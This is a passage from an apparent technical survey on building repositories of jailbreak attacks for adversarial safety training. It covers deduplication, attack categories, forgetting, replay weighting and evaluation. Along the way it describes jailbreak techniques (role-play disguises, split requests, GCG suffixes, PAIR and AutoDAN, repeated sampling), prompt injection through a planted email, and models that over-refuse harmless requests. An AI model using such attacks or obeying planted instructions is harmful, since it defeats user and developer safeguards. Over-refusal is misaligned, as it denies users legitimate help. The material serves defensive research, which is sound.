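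Comparing wording and comparing meaning can each remove attacks worth keeping. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a collection of prompts for image generators, avoids MinHash because it can delete prompts that share a template but ask for different things. Many attacks also share a template, such as one role-play story used for a hundred different requests. When meanings are compared using an embedding that mainly reflects the topic, a role-play prompt and a translated prompt asking for the same poison will count as near-copies, although they exploit different weaknesses.

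A builder can reduce both errors by storing the harmful request and the method of disguise separately, and treating two attacks as duplicates only if they match on both. It also helps to read some pairs just above and below the threshold before deleting anything, and to record the number of copies of each attack, because it shows how easily the attacker finds each failure.

### Failures that have no category

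Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, argue against relying on text distance at all, since two prompts can be far apart in wording or embedding and still be the same kind of attack. Yun and colleagues likewise found that distance between embeddings can hide narrow coverage. Wang and colleagues therefore use a grid like Rainbow Teaming's, but store several prompts in each cell. When a cell is full, a new prompt replaces the one with the lowest harm score, provided that its own score is higher. (Their repository supplies training data for the attackers, not the target.)

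The two methods also assign prompts to cells differently. Rainbow Teaming files a prompt under the category the rewriting model was asked to aim for. This avoids classification errors, but a prompt meant as slang stays in the slang cell even if it contains none. Wang and colleagues have models classify each finished prompt by what it appears to contain, so any bias in those models affects the whole grid.

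Under any selection method, a fixed grid keeps a failure only by chance if no cell covers it. Rainbow Teaming's ten attack styles don't include asking directly for harmful content. Wang and colleagues added this as an eleventh style, and the omission matters because R2D2 complied with plain harmful requests more often than with requests that carried a GCG suffix. Wang and colleagues' 14 kinds of harm also include defamation, privacy violations and false information about elections, none of which has its own category in Rainbow Teaming. A grid can therefore reach 100% coverage, with an attack in every cell, and still lack these failures.

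An easy precaution is to reserve some places in the stored set for attacks chosen at random from all confirmed successes, whatever their category. An "other" category also helps if someone regularly reads the attacks in it and adds new categories when patterns appear.

*Adversarial Déjà Vu*, from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, derives its categories from the attacks themselves. Its hypothesis is that new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) are mostly new combinations of old skills, such as giving the model a persona or splitting a request into innocent-looking parts. An automated pipeline extracted the skills from 32 attack papers published over two years and compressed them into a sparse dictionary, a list of basic skills in which any one attack needs only a few. Language models wrote a readable description of each basic skill.

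The researchers tested the hypothesis on attacks that had not been used to build the dictionary. Small combinations of earlier skills explained these attacks well, and the explanations improved as the dictionary covered more skills. Some of that improvement is automatic, because adding entries can't make the dictionary worse at describing a new attack. The training results are more relevant to a builder. Training on varied combinations of skills instead of individual attacks made models substantially more resistant to unseen attacks, including ones spread over several turns of conversation, while over-refusal stayed low. Covering more skills was important for this, and adding more data alone was not enough.

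Greedy selection can easily account for skills. An attack can have several skills, so its coverage gain is $\lambda$ times the number of its skills that the repository lacks. For example, a translated role-play prompt could cover two. If combinations matter, a builder can count pairs of skills instead, but the number of pairs grows quickly, and 20 skills already make 190 pairs.

A dictionary built from published papers also has gaps, and a completely new skill will have no entry. But the gap is easier to notice than a missing cell in a grid, because its entries will describe the new attack poorly. A builder can set such attacks aside for a person to read, and keep the real ones even if their scores are low.

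## Storing, replaying and removing attacks

Training again on an attack that the model already resists teaches it very little, and deleting the attack would make room for something more useful. The main argument for keeping it is that later training can make the model forget how to resist it, and a builder who has deleted the attack may not notice.

### Two studies of forgetting

In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) encountered forgetting when they trained image classifiers on gradually stronger attacks. They divided training into lessons. In lesson $l$, the network trained on PGD attacks with $l$ steps, each covering $1/l$ of the allowed pixel change, so later lessons used a finer search. When accuracy had not improved for ten epochs, they restored the best version of the network and started the next lesson.

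On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, one network resisted almost every six-step attack after the seven-step lesson, but its accuracy against those attacks fell below 10% during the nine-step lesson. Six-step and nine-step attacks have the same limit on pixel changes and differ only in how finely they search, so a small change in the attack was enough to cause forgetting.

Cai and colleagues then built each batch from equal numbers of examples at every strength, from unaltered images up to the strength of the current lesson. They measured the share of images that a network classified correctly at every strength it had trained on. On SVHN, mixing raised this share from 10.7% to 79.0% for one network design and from 8.3% to 65.2% for another. On CIFAR-10, the gains were only 6 and 9 percentage points.

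When the tests also included PGD attacks with up to 100 steps and attacks of other kinds, accuracy was below 3% for all four mixed networks. Mixing had preserved resistance to short PGD runs, but the networks apparently had little general resistance to preserve. Cai and colleagues reached 66–76% accuracy by also rounding each pixel to one of 16 levels before classification. They acknowledge that other researchers had easily broken defences based on rounding alone, so these figures may depend on how well the attacks dealt with the rounding.

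The method needs no repository, because a program can generate weak PGD attacks on demand. Stored copies matter more when nobody can regenerate the attacks, as with those written by people or by an attacker model that has since changed.

In *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training*, Wang and colleagues do store old examples. Their classifier learns one attack method per stage, from 1,000 images, and rehearses a buffer of up to 1,000 earlier examples. To fill the buffer, they make $A$ altered copies of each example, with changed colours, a slant or a missing patch, and compute

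$$r(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{A}\max_c Q_c$$

where $Q_c$ is the number of copies that the model assigns to class $c$. If all the copies get the same label, $r$ is 0. They sort the examples by $r$ and keep them at even intervals along the list, to get both typical and borderline ones.

Each stage selects the next buffer from the old buffer and the new attacks combined. If both contain 1,000 examples with similar scores, each stage drops about half of the old ones, and about 3% remain after five stages. A builder who wants every period equally represented can use reservoir sampling instead. Once the buffer holds its maximum of $C$ attacks, the $n$th attack to arrive has probability $C/n$ of replacing a random stored attack, which gives every attack so far the same chance of being in the buffer.

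Adding replay raised accuracy against five attacks by 2.6 to 4.5 points, and accuracy on clean images from 80.2% to 82.9%. The models with and without replay both had a loss term that kept their predictions close to those of the previous stage. The tests were fairly easy because the attacks did not use the defended model's parameters. Wang and colleagues didn't test a random buffer of the same size, so the result supports replay in general but not their way of choosing examples.

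Replay and the extra loss term together also improved accuracy by 1.8 to 5.3 points on attack methods not used in training. The model couldn't have forgotten attacks it was never trained on, so part of the benefit probably comes from more varied training data.

### Three attacks that take turns

A small invented game with three attacks and three defences shows how forgetting can keep a training loop cycling. Each repair opens another weakness. The table gives the attack success rates.

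| | Defence 1 | Defence 2 | Defence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Attack 2 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Attack 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |

Suppose the defender trains only on the newest attack. Training on attack 1 produces defence 1, which leaves the model vulnerable to attack 2. Training on attack 2 produces defence 2, which attack 3 defeats every time. Training on attack 3 produces defence 3, which stops attack 3 but allows attack 1 to work again. This cycle can repeat forever, with every new search finding an attack that works 100% of the time.

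Now suppose the defender stores every attack and may choose a defence at random for each input. After each search, the defender sets the probability of choosing each defence so that the highest success rate of any stored attack is as low as possible.

| Stored attacks | Best mixture of defences | Highest success rate in the store | Highest success rate of any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defence 1 always | 0% | 100% (attack 2) |
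| 1, 2 | Defence 1 a third of the time, otherwise defence 2 | 33% | 83% (attack 3) |
| 1, 2, 3 | Each defence a third of the time | 50% | 50% |

For the second row, let $p$ be the probability of using defence 1. Attack 1 succeeds with probability $(1-p)/2$ and attack 2 with probability $p$, and these are equal when $p = 1/3$. Attack 3 then succeeds with probability $\tfrac13 \times 0.5 + \tfrac23 \times 1 = 0.83$. Once the store holds all three attacks, the best mixture limits each to a 50% success rate, and no further search can find anything better.

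The success rate on the stored attacks rises from 0% to 50% while the true worst-case success rate falls from 100% to 50%, so a builder who watched only the stored attacks would think the model was getting worse.

The example assumes that the repairs conflict. A large network may be able to learn all three at once, as Cai and colleagues' networks partly did with attacks of different strengths. Training on the accumulated set could then bring all three success rates close to zero.

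### Fictitious play and double oracle

Game theorists have proved that methods of this kind work under certain conditions. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the double-oracle method to plan how a robot could cross a room without being seen by hidden sensors. The algorithm keeps a list of the robot's paths and a list of the opponent's sensor placements. It finds the best random mixture for each side using only the listed options, then adds to each list that side's best reply to the other side's mixture. When both replies are already on the lists, the mixtures are optimal for the whole game.

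The proof bounds the cost the robot can achieve in the full game. The robot's best reply gives a lower limit, and the opponent's best reply gives an upper limit. If both replies are already on the lists, the limits are equal. This must happen eventually, because the game has finitely many options and the algorithm never deletes any from the lists.

The lists can stay short. In one problem with 328 sensor placements, the algorithm finished in 47 iterations. It adds at most one placement per iteration, so it considered no more than 48. In another problem, it took 18 seconds, while solving the whole game directly took 8,713. These results give some hope that a small repository can stand in for a huge space of attacks. But some games need exponentially many iterations, and the method requires an exact best reply from both sides. The robot could compute one with a standard shortest-path algorithm,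 but neither PGD nor an attacker language model can guarantee the best attack.

Fictitious play is an older and simpler method in which each player chooses the best single reply to the average of the opponent's past moves. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that both players' averages approach optimal play in any finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss. In her numerical examples, the averages seemed to converge faster when the players took turns, as the attacker and the target do in a training loop, than when they moved at the same time.

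In the three-attack game, fictitious play starts with defence 1 because only attack 1 is known. Once attack 2 is recorded, the two attacks have the lowest average success rate against defence 2, so fictitious play adds defence 2. Attack 3 then succeeds 75% of the time against an even mixture of defences 1 and 2. Once attack 3 is recorded, all three defences do equally well against the recorded attacks. Choosing defence 3 gives an even mixture of the three, against which no attack succeeds more than 50% of the time. In later rounds, the average mixture of defences moves away from this even mixture and back again, by amounts that shrink towards zero.

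The defences appear in the order 1, 2, 3, as they did when the defender trained only on the newest attack. The individual choices can keep rotating, and only their average settles. Robinson's theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the latest model on its own. To get the benefit of the average, a developer would have to save every version of the model and choose one at random for each input.

Two studies of image classifiers suggest that this also happens outside small games. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) describes a case with points on a line. Half the points are blue, all at 0, and the other half are red, split evenly between −1 and 1. One classifier labels only points left of −1/2 as red, and another labels only points right of 1/2 as red. The attacker can move each point by up to 1, which is enough to make either classifier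 wrong about every point. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between them, the attacker has to move each blue point left or right without knowing which classifier it will face. Half of those attacks fail, so the error rate drops from 100% to 75%.

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui et al., 2020) proves that a fixed classifier and a fixed attack can never reach an equilibrium if the attacker is penalized even slightly for altering inputs. To limit the penalty, the attacker moves only the examples near the decision boundary, and only just across it. The strip they leave then contains only the other class, so the classifier's best response is to relabel the strip. This shifts the boundary and calls for a new attack. The paper also proves that some random mixture of classifiers has better worst-case performance than any single classifier. In its CIFAR-10 experiment, a mixture had 55%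 accuracy under an adaptive PGD attack, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training.

Randomness helps less when an attacker can try again. A prompt that works half the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in five attempts, and someone seeking instructions for a weapon needs only one answer. For language models, the more useful lesson from these games is probably to keep old attacks in training rather than rely on chance to stop them.

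### The hard-example cache

Object-detection researchers faced a similar storage problem. One photograph can contain around 100,000 windows that a detector should reject, too many to train on together. Felzenszwalb and colleagues solved this with a cache of hard examples. They proved that their procedure finds the same solution as training on the entire dataset, according to *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016).

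Their detector was a support vector machine, a classifier with the loss $\max(0,\ 1 - y f(x))$ on each example, where $y$ is 1 or −1 and $f(x)$ is the model's score. An example is easy if $y f(x)$ is above 1, and its loss is then exactly zero. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Train the model to the optimum on the cache.
2. Stop if the cache already contains every hard example in the full dataset.
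3. Remove any number of easy examples from the cache.
4. Add at least one hard example that the cache lacks.

When the algorithm stops, every example outside the cache has zero loss, so no other solution can do better on the full dataset. Removing easy examples doesn't change the loss near the current solution, and the lowest loss achievable on the cache never falls. That lowest loss rises each time a new hard example changes the solution, and there are only finitely many possible caches, so the algorithm must eventually stop.

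Deletion is harmless here for reasons that don't apply to neural networks. The loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and has a single minimum, whereas training a network can end at many solutions. A network's usual loss, $-\log p$, also never reaches zero. One hundred solved attacks that the model answers correctly with probability 0.99 contribute as much loss as one that it answers correctly with probability 0.37, so removing all hundred changes what the model learns.

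The cache algorithm can also search the full dataset again, so an example it removed as easy can return if it later becomes hard. An attack repository has no complete dataset to search, so if the builder deletes an attack and the weakness comes back, the next search for attacks may not find it. By 2016, the leading neural object detectors no longer used procedures like the cache algorithm.

### Cutting sets

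Engineers use a method that looks even more like an attack repository. Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, consider designs that must work under every condition in a range, such as an antenna array whose antennas may each be slightly out of place. Their algorithm finds the best design for the stored conditions, searches for the condition under which that design fails worst, adds that condition to the store, and repeats.

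Suppose a design $x$ violates a requirement by more than a tolerance $V$ under some condition. The algorithm stores this condition, and every later design has to satisfy the requirement under it. If changing the design by one unit of distance can change the violation by at most $G$, all later designs must be more than $V/G$ away from $x$. Only a limited number of designs that far apart can fit in a bounded space. With $n$ design variables inside a ball of radius $R$, the number of rounds $K$ is at most

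$$K \le \left(\frac{RG}{V} + 1\right)^n$$

The bound is finite but enormous, at $10^{50}$ for 50 variables and $RG/V = 9$. In practice the method was far faster, and it found a very good design for 40 antennas in about ten rounds. When every antenna was exactly in place, the robust design let through more signal from unwanted directions than an ordinary design did, with a maximum of 0.205 compared with 0.0026. In the worst case, the robust design's maximum rose only to 0.212.

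This argument doesn't need convexity, which Mutapcic and Boyd use only to make the design step solvable. It does need that step to succeed, because each new design has to meet every stored requirement. A retrained network may still fail on some stored attacks, like the 8 out of 40 in the earlier two-round example, and then nothing stops it from repeating earlier mistakes. Even if everything else held, the bound would be meaningless with billions of parameters as $n$.

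The proof also assumes that the search finds the worst condition every time. An approximate search can miss violations, so the algorithm may stop too soon and return a fragile design as robust. Mutapcic and Boyd recommend making the final search as thorough as possible to reduce this risk. The advice also suits adversarial training, where a search may fail to find an attack because it is too weak.

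### Rescoring and removing stored attacks

These proofs show the risks of deleting attacks from a repository, but not exactly which ones to delete. In a test on a problem with 50 variables, Mutapcic and Boyd limited the stored set to the 250 conditions that the current design violated most. The algorithm still reached the optimum, but more slowly and erratically, because it had to find some of the discarded conditions again.

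Removing attacks by score requires up-to-date scores, but retesting a full repository of 4,000 attacks with four replies each takes 16,000 replies. If the trainer rescores only the attacks it replays, as Yu and colleagues do, a low score can persist after it is out of date, because the trainer rarely replays low-scoring attacks. Even if every attack were equally likely to be drawn, about 30% of a full repository would go untested for ten rounds at their settings.

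A remedy that takes little compute is to start every round by retesting the 5% of attacks with the oldest scores, whether or not the trainer replays them. This keeps every score at most 20 rounds old and, for 4,000 attacks, takes 800 replies per round.

Removing attacks by age is easy and keeps the repository close to what the current attacker produces. But it removes the oldest attacks first, and the model has had the most time to become vulnerable to those again. Removing solved attacks instead makes room for attacks that still need work, but the builder needs good evidence that an attack is solved. If an attack fails in all $n$ independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Twenty failures are therefore consistent with a success rate of up to about 14%, and lowering that limit to 5% takes 59. Random removal, as in R2D2's resets,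 needs no scores but may delete an attack that still works.

A builder can archive solved attacks instead of deleting them, and return one to training if it starts working again, much as the cache algorithm brings back examples that become hard. Disk space is rarely the limit, since four thousand prompts of 2,000 characters take up only about 8 megabytes. The capacity $C$ instead limits the time for training and retesting.

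Some archived attacks should also be rerun regularly to check for forgetting. If 5% of solved attacks have started working again, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. The sample should cover each type of failure, because forgetting may affect only one type.

The check sample has to stay out of replay. Otherwise, the model may keep resisting those particular prompts while losing its resistance to similar ones. When an attack in the sample starts working again, the builder can return other attacks of the same type to training and leave the sample unchanged.

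### Replay in proportion to score

Once the repository holds more attacks than a batch can use, the trainer has to choose which to replay. Prioritised replay, a technique from reinforcement learning, draws attack $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{s_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j s_j^{\alpha}}$$

where $s_i$ is the attack's score. With $\alpha = 0$ every attack has the same chance, and higher values favour high scores more strongly. The builder should give every attack a small minimum score, because one with a score of zero would never be drawn again.

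Drawing some attacks more often also changes the objective. The model then minimises an average in which those attacks count for more. The usual correction multiplies the loss on each drawn attack by

$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of attacks in the repository. Take four attacks, one drawn 70% of the time and the others 10% each. With $\beta = 1$, the common one gets a weight of $1/(4 \times 0.7) = 0.36$ and the others get 2.5. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.25 for all four, so on average the model trains as if the draws had been equal. Trainers often divide all the weights by the largest one, which here gives 0.14 and 1, so that a rare draw can't cause an unusually large update.

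With full correction, priorities no longer affect which attacks matter most. They affect only how noisy the training updates are, and can make training more efficient if high-scoring attacks also produce the largest updates. $\beta$ should be near 1 if the scores serve only to speed up training on the whole repository. If the builder wants the most dangerous failures fixed first, some of the bias is desirable, and the min-max objective similarly puts all its weight on the worst case.

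Errors in the scores make a strong bias risky, because a false success that keeps its high score will take up a large share of every batch. Setting $\beta$ between 0 and 1 is a compromise, as is drawing half of the stored attacks by priority and half at random.

### How much of the batch to give to attacks

The stored share $r$ sets how many examples in a batch are attacks, but each attack can also count for more or less than an ordinary example. Kurakin and colleagues control the two separately in their ImageNet experiments:

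$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{clean}} L_i + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{attacked}} L_i\right)$$

A batch has $m$ images, of which $k$ are attacked, and $\lambda$ is the weight of an attacked image relative to a clean one. The experiments used $m = 32$, $k = 16$ and $\lambda = 0.3$, so half of the images were attacked, but they made up only $4.8/20.8$, or 23%, of the total weight.

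They also varied the number of attacked images. The second column below is based on the assumption that $\lambda$ stayed at 0.3. The last column gives accuracy under one-step attacks that change each pixel by up to 8 levels.

| Attacked images out of 32 | Share of total weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 78.2% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 4% | 78.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 9% | 78.1% | 72.6% |
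| 16 | 23% | 77.6% | 76.1% |
| 24 | 47% | 77.1% | 76.2% |
| 32 | 100% | 76.3% | 75.9% |

Most of the benefit came from the first four attacked images, with no loss of clean accuracy. Beyond 16 attacked images, accuracy under attack hardly changed and clean accuracy kept falling. Larger perturbations needed a bigger share. For changes of up to 16 levels, going from 4 attacked images to 16 raised accuracy from 65.8% to 75.4%. Training and testing both used fresh attacks of the same weak type, so the best share for a repository of varied prompts could be quite different. The table is still a good reason to try small shares first.

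In language models, the weight given to attacks also depends on the length of the replies. Suppose half of a batch is attacks with 20-token refusals and the other half is ordinary prompts with 300-token answers. If the trainer averages the loss over all tokens, the attacks get only $20/320$, or about 6%, of the weight. Averaging the loss within each reply, then across replies, would restore the intended half.

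### What the model should answer

Each stored prompt needs an answer for the model to learn, and a refusal isn't always the right one. In OpenAI's demonstration, the browser agent should have ignored the planted email and written the out-of-office reply. If an agent learned to refuse the whole task, anyone who can send an email could stop the user's work. For prompt injection, the best answer to store is usually the one the model would give without the planted instructions.

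Stored answers also become outdated. If a developer changes the rules on, say, medical questions, training on old refusals will keep teaching the model the old rules. Recording which version of the rules each answer follows makes the outdated ones easy to find and rewrite.

Attacks built using correct labels can teach a network a shortcut. Kurakin and colleagues trained an image classifier on one-step attacks that used each image's correct label to compute the perturbation. The network then classified 88.7% of attacked images correctly but only 76.6% of clean ones, because the perturbations followed such a simple pattern that it had learned to read the label from them. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking, and it disappeared when they used attacks that didn't depend on the correct label.

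If every role-play prompt in the repository ends in a refusal, a model can learn to refuse based on the role-play form alone. Suppose a batch has 16 role-play attacks and the ordinary data adds one harmless role-play prompt. A model that refused all 17 because of their form would be right 94% of the time. This leads to over-refusal, since most people who ask for role play want a story or a game.

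Adding 15 more harmless role-play prompts would bring this down to 50%. The role-play form alone would then not help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so it would have to rely on the content of the request. Ordinary conversations are a poor substitute for these prompts because few of them look like attacks. R2D2 was trained on ordinary conversations and still refused some harmless requests.

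A harmless look-alike can share an attack's disguise or its subject. In one example, the role-play story stays the same but the request is for a bread recipe. In another, the user asks directly how to store a household poison safely. Training needs both kinds because the first makes the model less likely to refuse every role play, and the second every mention of poison.

If the builder stores each attack's disguise separately from its harmful request, as suggested above for finding duplicates, a program can make look-alikes by putting harmless requests into the same disguise. Look-alikes that share an attack's subject need more care, because a safety question can be hard to tell from a request for instructions. The model will learn to answer any harmful request that gets in by mistake, so a person should check a sample of these prompts before training. The builder should also keep some look-alikes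 of both kinds out of training, to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests it hasn't seen.

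## Testing whether selection helped

A retrained model may resist more attacks because the builder selected the training attacks well, or just because it trained on attacks. To tell these apart, the builder needs an experiment in which only the selection rule differs.

### One pool, four arms

The builder generates one pool of candidate attacks against the starting model, then checks and scores them all. Suppose 1,000 attacks are confirmed and the repository has room for 200. The builder makes four copies of the starting model, called arms, and trains each on a different part of the pool.

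| Arm | Attacks used | What comparing it with the selected arm shows |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 0 | Whether training on attacks helped at all |
| All | 1,000 | Whether leaving out 800 did harm |
| Random | 200 | Whether the selection rule helped |
| Selected | 200 | |

The arm without attacks should still learn to refuse the same harmful requests in their plain form. Otherwise the arms would also differ in ordinary safety training, a problem that made it harder to compare R2D2 with Zephyr.

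All four arms should get the same number of training updates, though this means attacks will repeat at different rates. With 400 updates and 16 stored attacks per batch, the model trains on each attack 32 times in the smaller sets and 6.4 times in the full one. Equal repetition would instead give the full arm five times as much training on attacks. Either choice leaves a difference between the arms, so the builder should report both the number of updates and the number of repetitions per attack. Comparing the selected arm with the random arm avoids the problem because their sets are the same size.

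Comparing selected and random sets from the same pool can hide how much compute selection takes. If finding 1,000 attacks took 50,000 queries to the target, a builder who chose at random could have stopped at about 10,000 queries, with 200 attacks. Selection needs all 50,000, plus 20,000 replies if scoring takes 20 attempts per attack. A selected set could therefore beat a random set from the same pool, yet do worse than random choice if the builder used the saved compute to find more attacks or train longer. Testing whether the selection rule is worth using, and not only whether it works, requires a second comparison at equal total compute.

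After the first retraining, each arm has a different model, so later searches find different attacks in each arm. Any gap between the arms then reflects both the selection rule and those searches. A one-round test best isolates the rule's effect, but a builder who plans to run many rounds should also run the whole loop for each arm.

A method can also succeed with little help from its selection rule. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples per round, of which at most 800 came from the pool of attacks. The pool took four rounds to reach 800 attacks, so their rule of favoring recent, high-loss attacks could only take effect from the fifth round. On several tasks, most of the fall in attack success had happened by the end of that round.

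### How many attacks and how many runs

Suppose that 10% of test attacks work on the random arm's model and 7% on the selected arm's, with 400 attacks on each. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{400} + \frac{0.07 \times 0.93}{400}} = 0.0197$$

The 3-point difference is only about 1.5 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.9 to 6.9 points, so the rule may have done nothing. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs

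$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.07 \times 0.93)}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}350 \text{ attacks}$$

Running the same attacks on both models can reduce this number. In the example, 40 of the 400 attacks work on the random arm's model and 28 work on the selected arm's. If 24 attacks work on both, then 16 work only on the random arm's model and 4 work only on the selected arm's. A paired test uses just those 20 attacks, and the difference becomes $(16-4)/\sqrt{20} = 2.7$ standard errors. Including several wordings of the same request has the opposite effect. If the 400 attacks are four wordings each of 100 requests, and results for wordings of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the 400 attacks provide only as much information as 160 independent ones.

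These calculations account for chance in the choice of test attacks but not in training. A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the order of the data. Suppose the true success rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of at least 4.2 points, however many attacks the builder tests. Five runs per arm reduce this minimum to 1.9 points, and detecting a 3-point effect with 80% probability takes about 16 runs per arm. Each run of the random arm should draw a new subset, since any one subset may be unusually good or bad.

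### Stored, unseen and adaptive attacks

Testing a model on a fixed set of stored attacks shows whether it learned to resist them and, later, whether it still does. This gives little evidence about what a new search would find. Thakur, Ding and Li (2020) tested networks on both stored and new attacks, using CIFAR-10, in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*. For each attack method, they added 50,000 adversarial images to the training data, retrained the network, tested it on stored attacks made from the test images, and then attacked it again.

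| Attack | Images fooled before retraining | Accuracy on stored attacks afterwards | Images fooled by a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern added to every image | 82% | 91.1% | 13% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 92.8% | 90.2% | 44.7% |
| DeepFool | 99% | 90.1% | 99% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 90.8% | 99% |

All four defences look equally good against the stored attacks. But DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which use the retrained network's gradients, fooled that network almost every time. Both search for the smallest change that works, so they may have needed larger changes after retraining, which a success rate alone would not show.

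Testing on unseen attack types shows whether the training also protects against attacks it didn't cover. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports results for an image classifier trained on attacks with a limit on the total change to the image. The classifier was 84% accurate under that type of attack, but only 7.6% accurate when the limit applied to each pixel separately and 5.3% when the attack shifted parts of the image. Its average accuracy over twelve types of attack was 46%, but it classified only 0.5% of images correctly under all twelve. An attacker can pick whichever type works, so the builder should report the results for each type as well as the average.

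Adaptive attacks come closest to what a determined attacker would do, but one attack isn't enough to rank two defences. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), PAIR succeeded 7.2% of the time against a model trained with the paper's method, AdvGame, and 37.2% of the time against one trained with an earlier method, Self-RedTeam. With GCG, the order was reversed: the attack succeeded 25.3% of the time against the AdvGame model and 23.4% against the Self-RedTeam model. A comparison of selection rules should include at least one adaptive attack of a kind that neither arm trained on.

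### R2D2 at four checkpoints

In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated R2D2's training on the same base model, using a regularly refreshed pool of 180 attacks, and tested checkpoints saved during training. For the fixed-set test, they made one set of GCG attacks from a single checkpoint and replayed it on all the others. At three checkpoints, they also made new GCG and AutoDAN attacks for 400 harmful behaviours. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, and asked people to grade the replies to 60 harmless requests.

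| Training step | Stored GCG attacks | New GCG attacks | New AutoDAN attacks | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Harmless requests answered at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | Not tested | Not tested | 100% | Not tested |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 15.8% | 66.4% | 63% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 27.0% | 22.8% | 87% |

At step 50, every attack fails, including new ones, because the model refuses everything. As it starts answering harmless requests again, attacks start to work too. At step 250, new GCG attacks succeed about twelve times as often as the stored ones, so testing only on stored attacks would underestimate how vulnerable the model has become.

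Counting refusals isn't enough to measure usefulness either. When Lan and colleagues removed a small part of the step-50 model's internal activity connected with refusal, the model refused none of the XSTest prompts, but all its replies to the 60 harmless requests were empty or nonsensical.

R2D2 did have some effect. At step 500, it complied with 25% of the stored attacks, compared with 57.8% for a control model trained only on ordinary conversations, though the control model refused only 7.6% of the safe XSTest prompts. The control model was never tested against new attacks, so it's unclear whether R2D2's 61.3% compliance on those is better or worse than the control's would have been.

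The study covers one model with 7 billion parameters, one seed, and adaptive tests with two attacks at three checkpoints. Its 61.3% is about ten times the 5.9% that Mazeika and colleagues reported for GCG against their R2D2 model. One reason for the gap may be that Lan and colleagues trained adapters, a small set of added parameters. With a single run, nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to chance.

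R2D2 chooses its attacks at random, so these results don't test a selection rule, but they do show how such a test could go wrong. If training on a selected set makes the model start refusing everything sooner, or stop later, its attack success rate will be lower at some steps even if it is no safer at the same level of usefulness. The builder can avoid this by plotting attack success against over-refusal for many checkpoints from each arm of the test, then comparing the arms where over-refusal is equal.

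### Better attacks or more attempts

New attacks can succeed more often because they fit the model better, or because the attacker gets more attempts. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, separated these explanations. They studied defences that need no training. A self-reminder adds a safety instruction after the user's message, and spotlighting marks the message as data that the model should not obey. The layered defence uses both and has the model review its own reply before releasing it. The researchers tested each defence on 300 harmful behaviours, first with one fixed prompt per behaviour and then with an attacker model that could rewrite its prompt and make up to ten attempts.

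| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompt | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed prompt | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, spotlighting looked slightly better than the self-reminder in the fixed test, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With ten attempts, spotlighting failed almost twice as often as the self-reminder. The layered defence had the lowest attack success rate in every column, but it raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama.

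Most of the increase on Qwen came from the extra attempts. In a sample of 100 behaviours, the fixed prompts had defeated the layered defence on 11. The attacker defeated it on 41 when it couldn't read the replies and on 48 when it could, but the difference between 41 and 48 could be due to chance. Repeating the attack with a new seed again gave 48 successes, but about a quarter of the behaviours changed outcome, so the total is far more reliable than a list of which behaviours the model resists.

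The number of attempts alone can decide a comparison. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one attack got 392 replies per request and GCG got only one reply. They also took harmful requests from another study and sent each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, using a setting that makes replies more random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the other study's 17 attack methods had reached 88%, although with a different judge.

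Each arm in a test of selection should therefore face the same attacker with the same number of attempts, and the builder should report success after one attempt and after all of them. This need not take a prohibitive amount of computing time. Bayoumi and colleagues took about four minutes to attack one behaviour on a consumer graphics card, and all eight of their full runs took about 165 hours.

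### Do the attacks run out?

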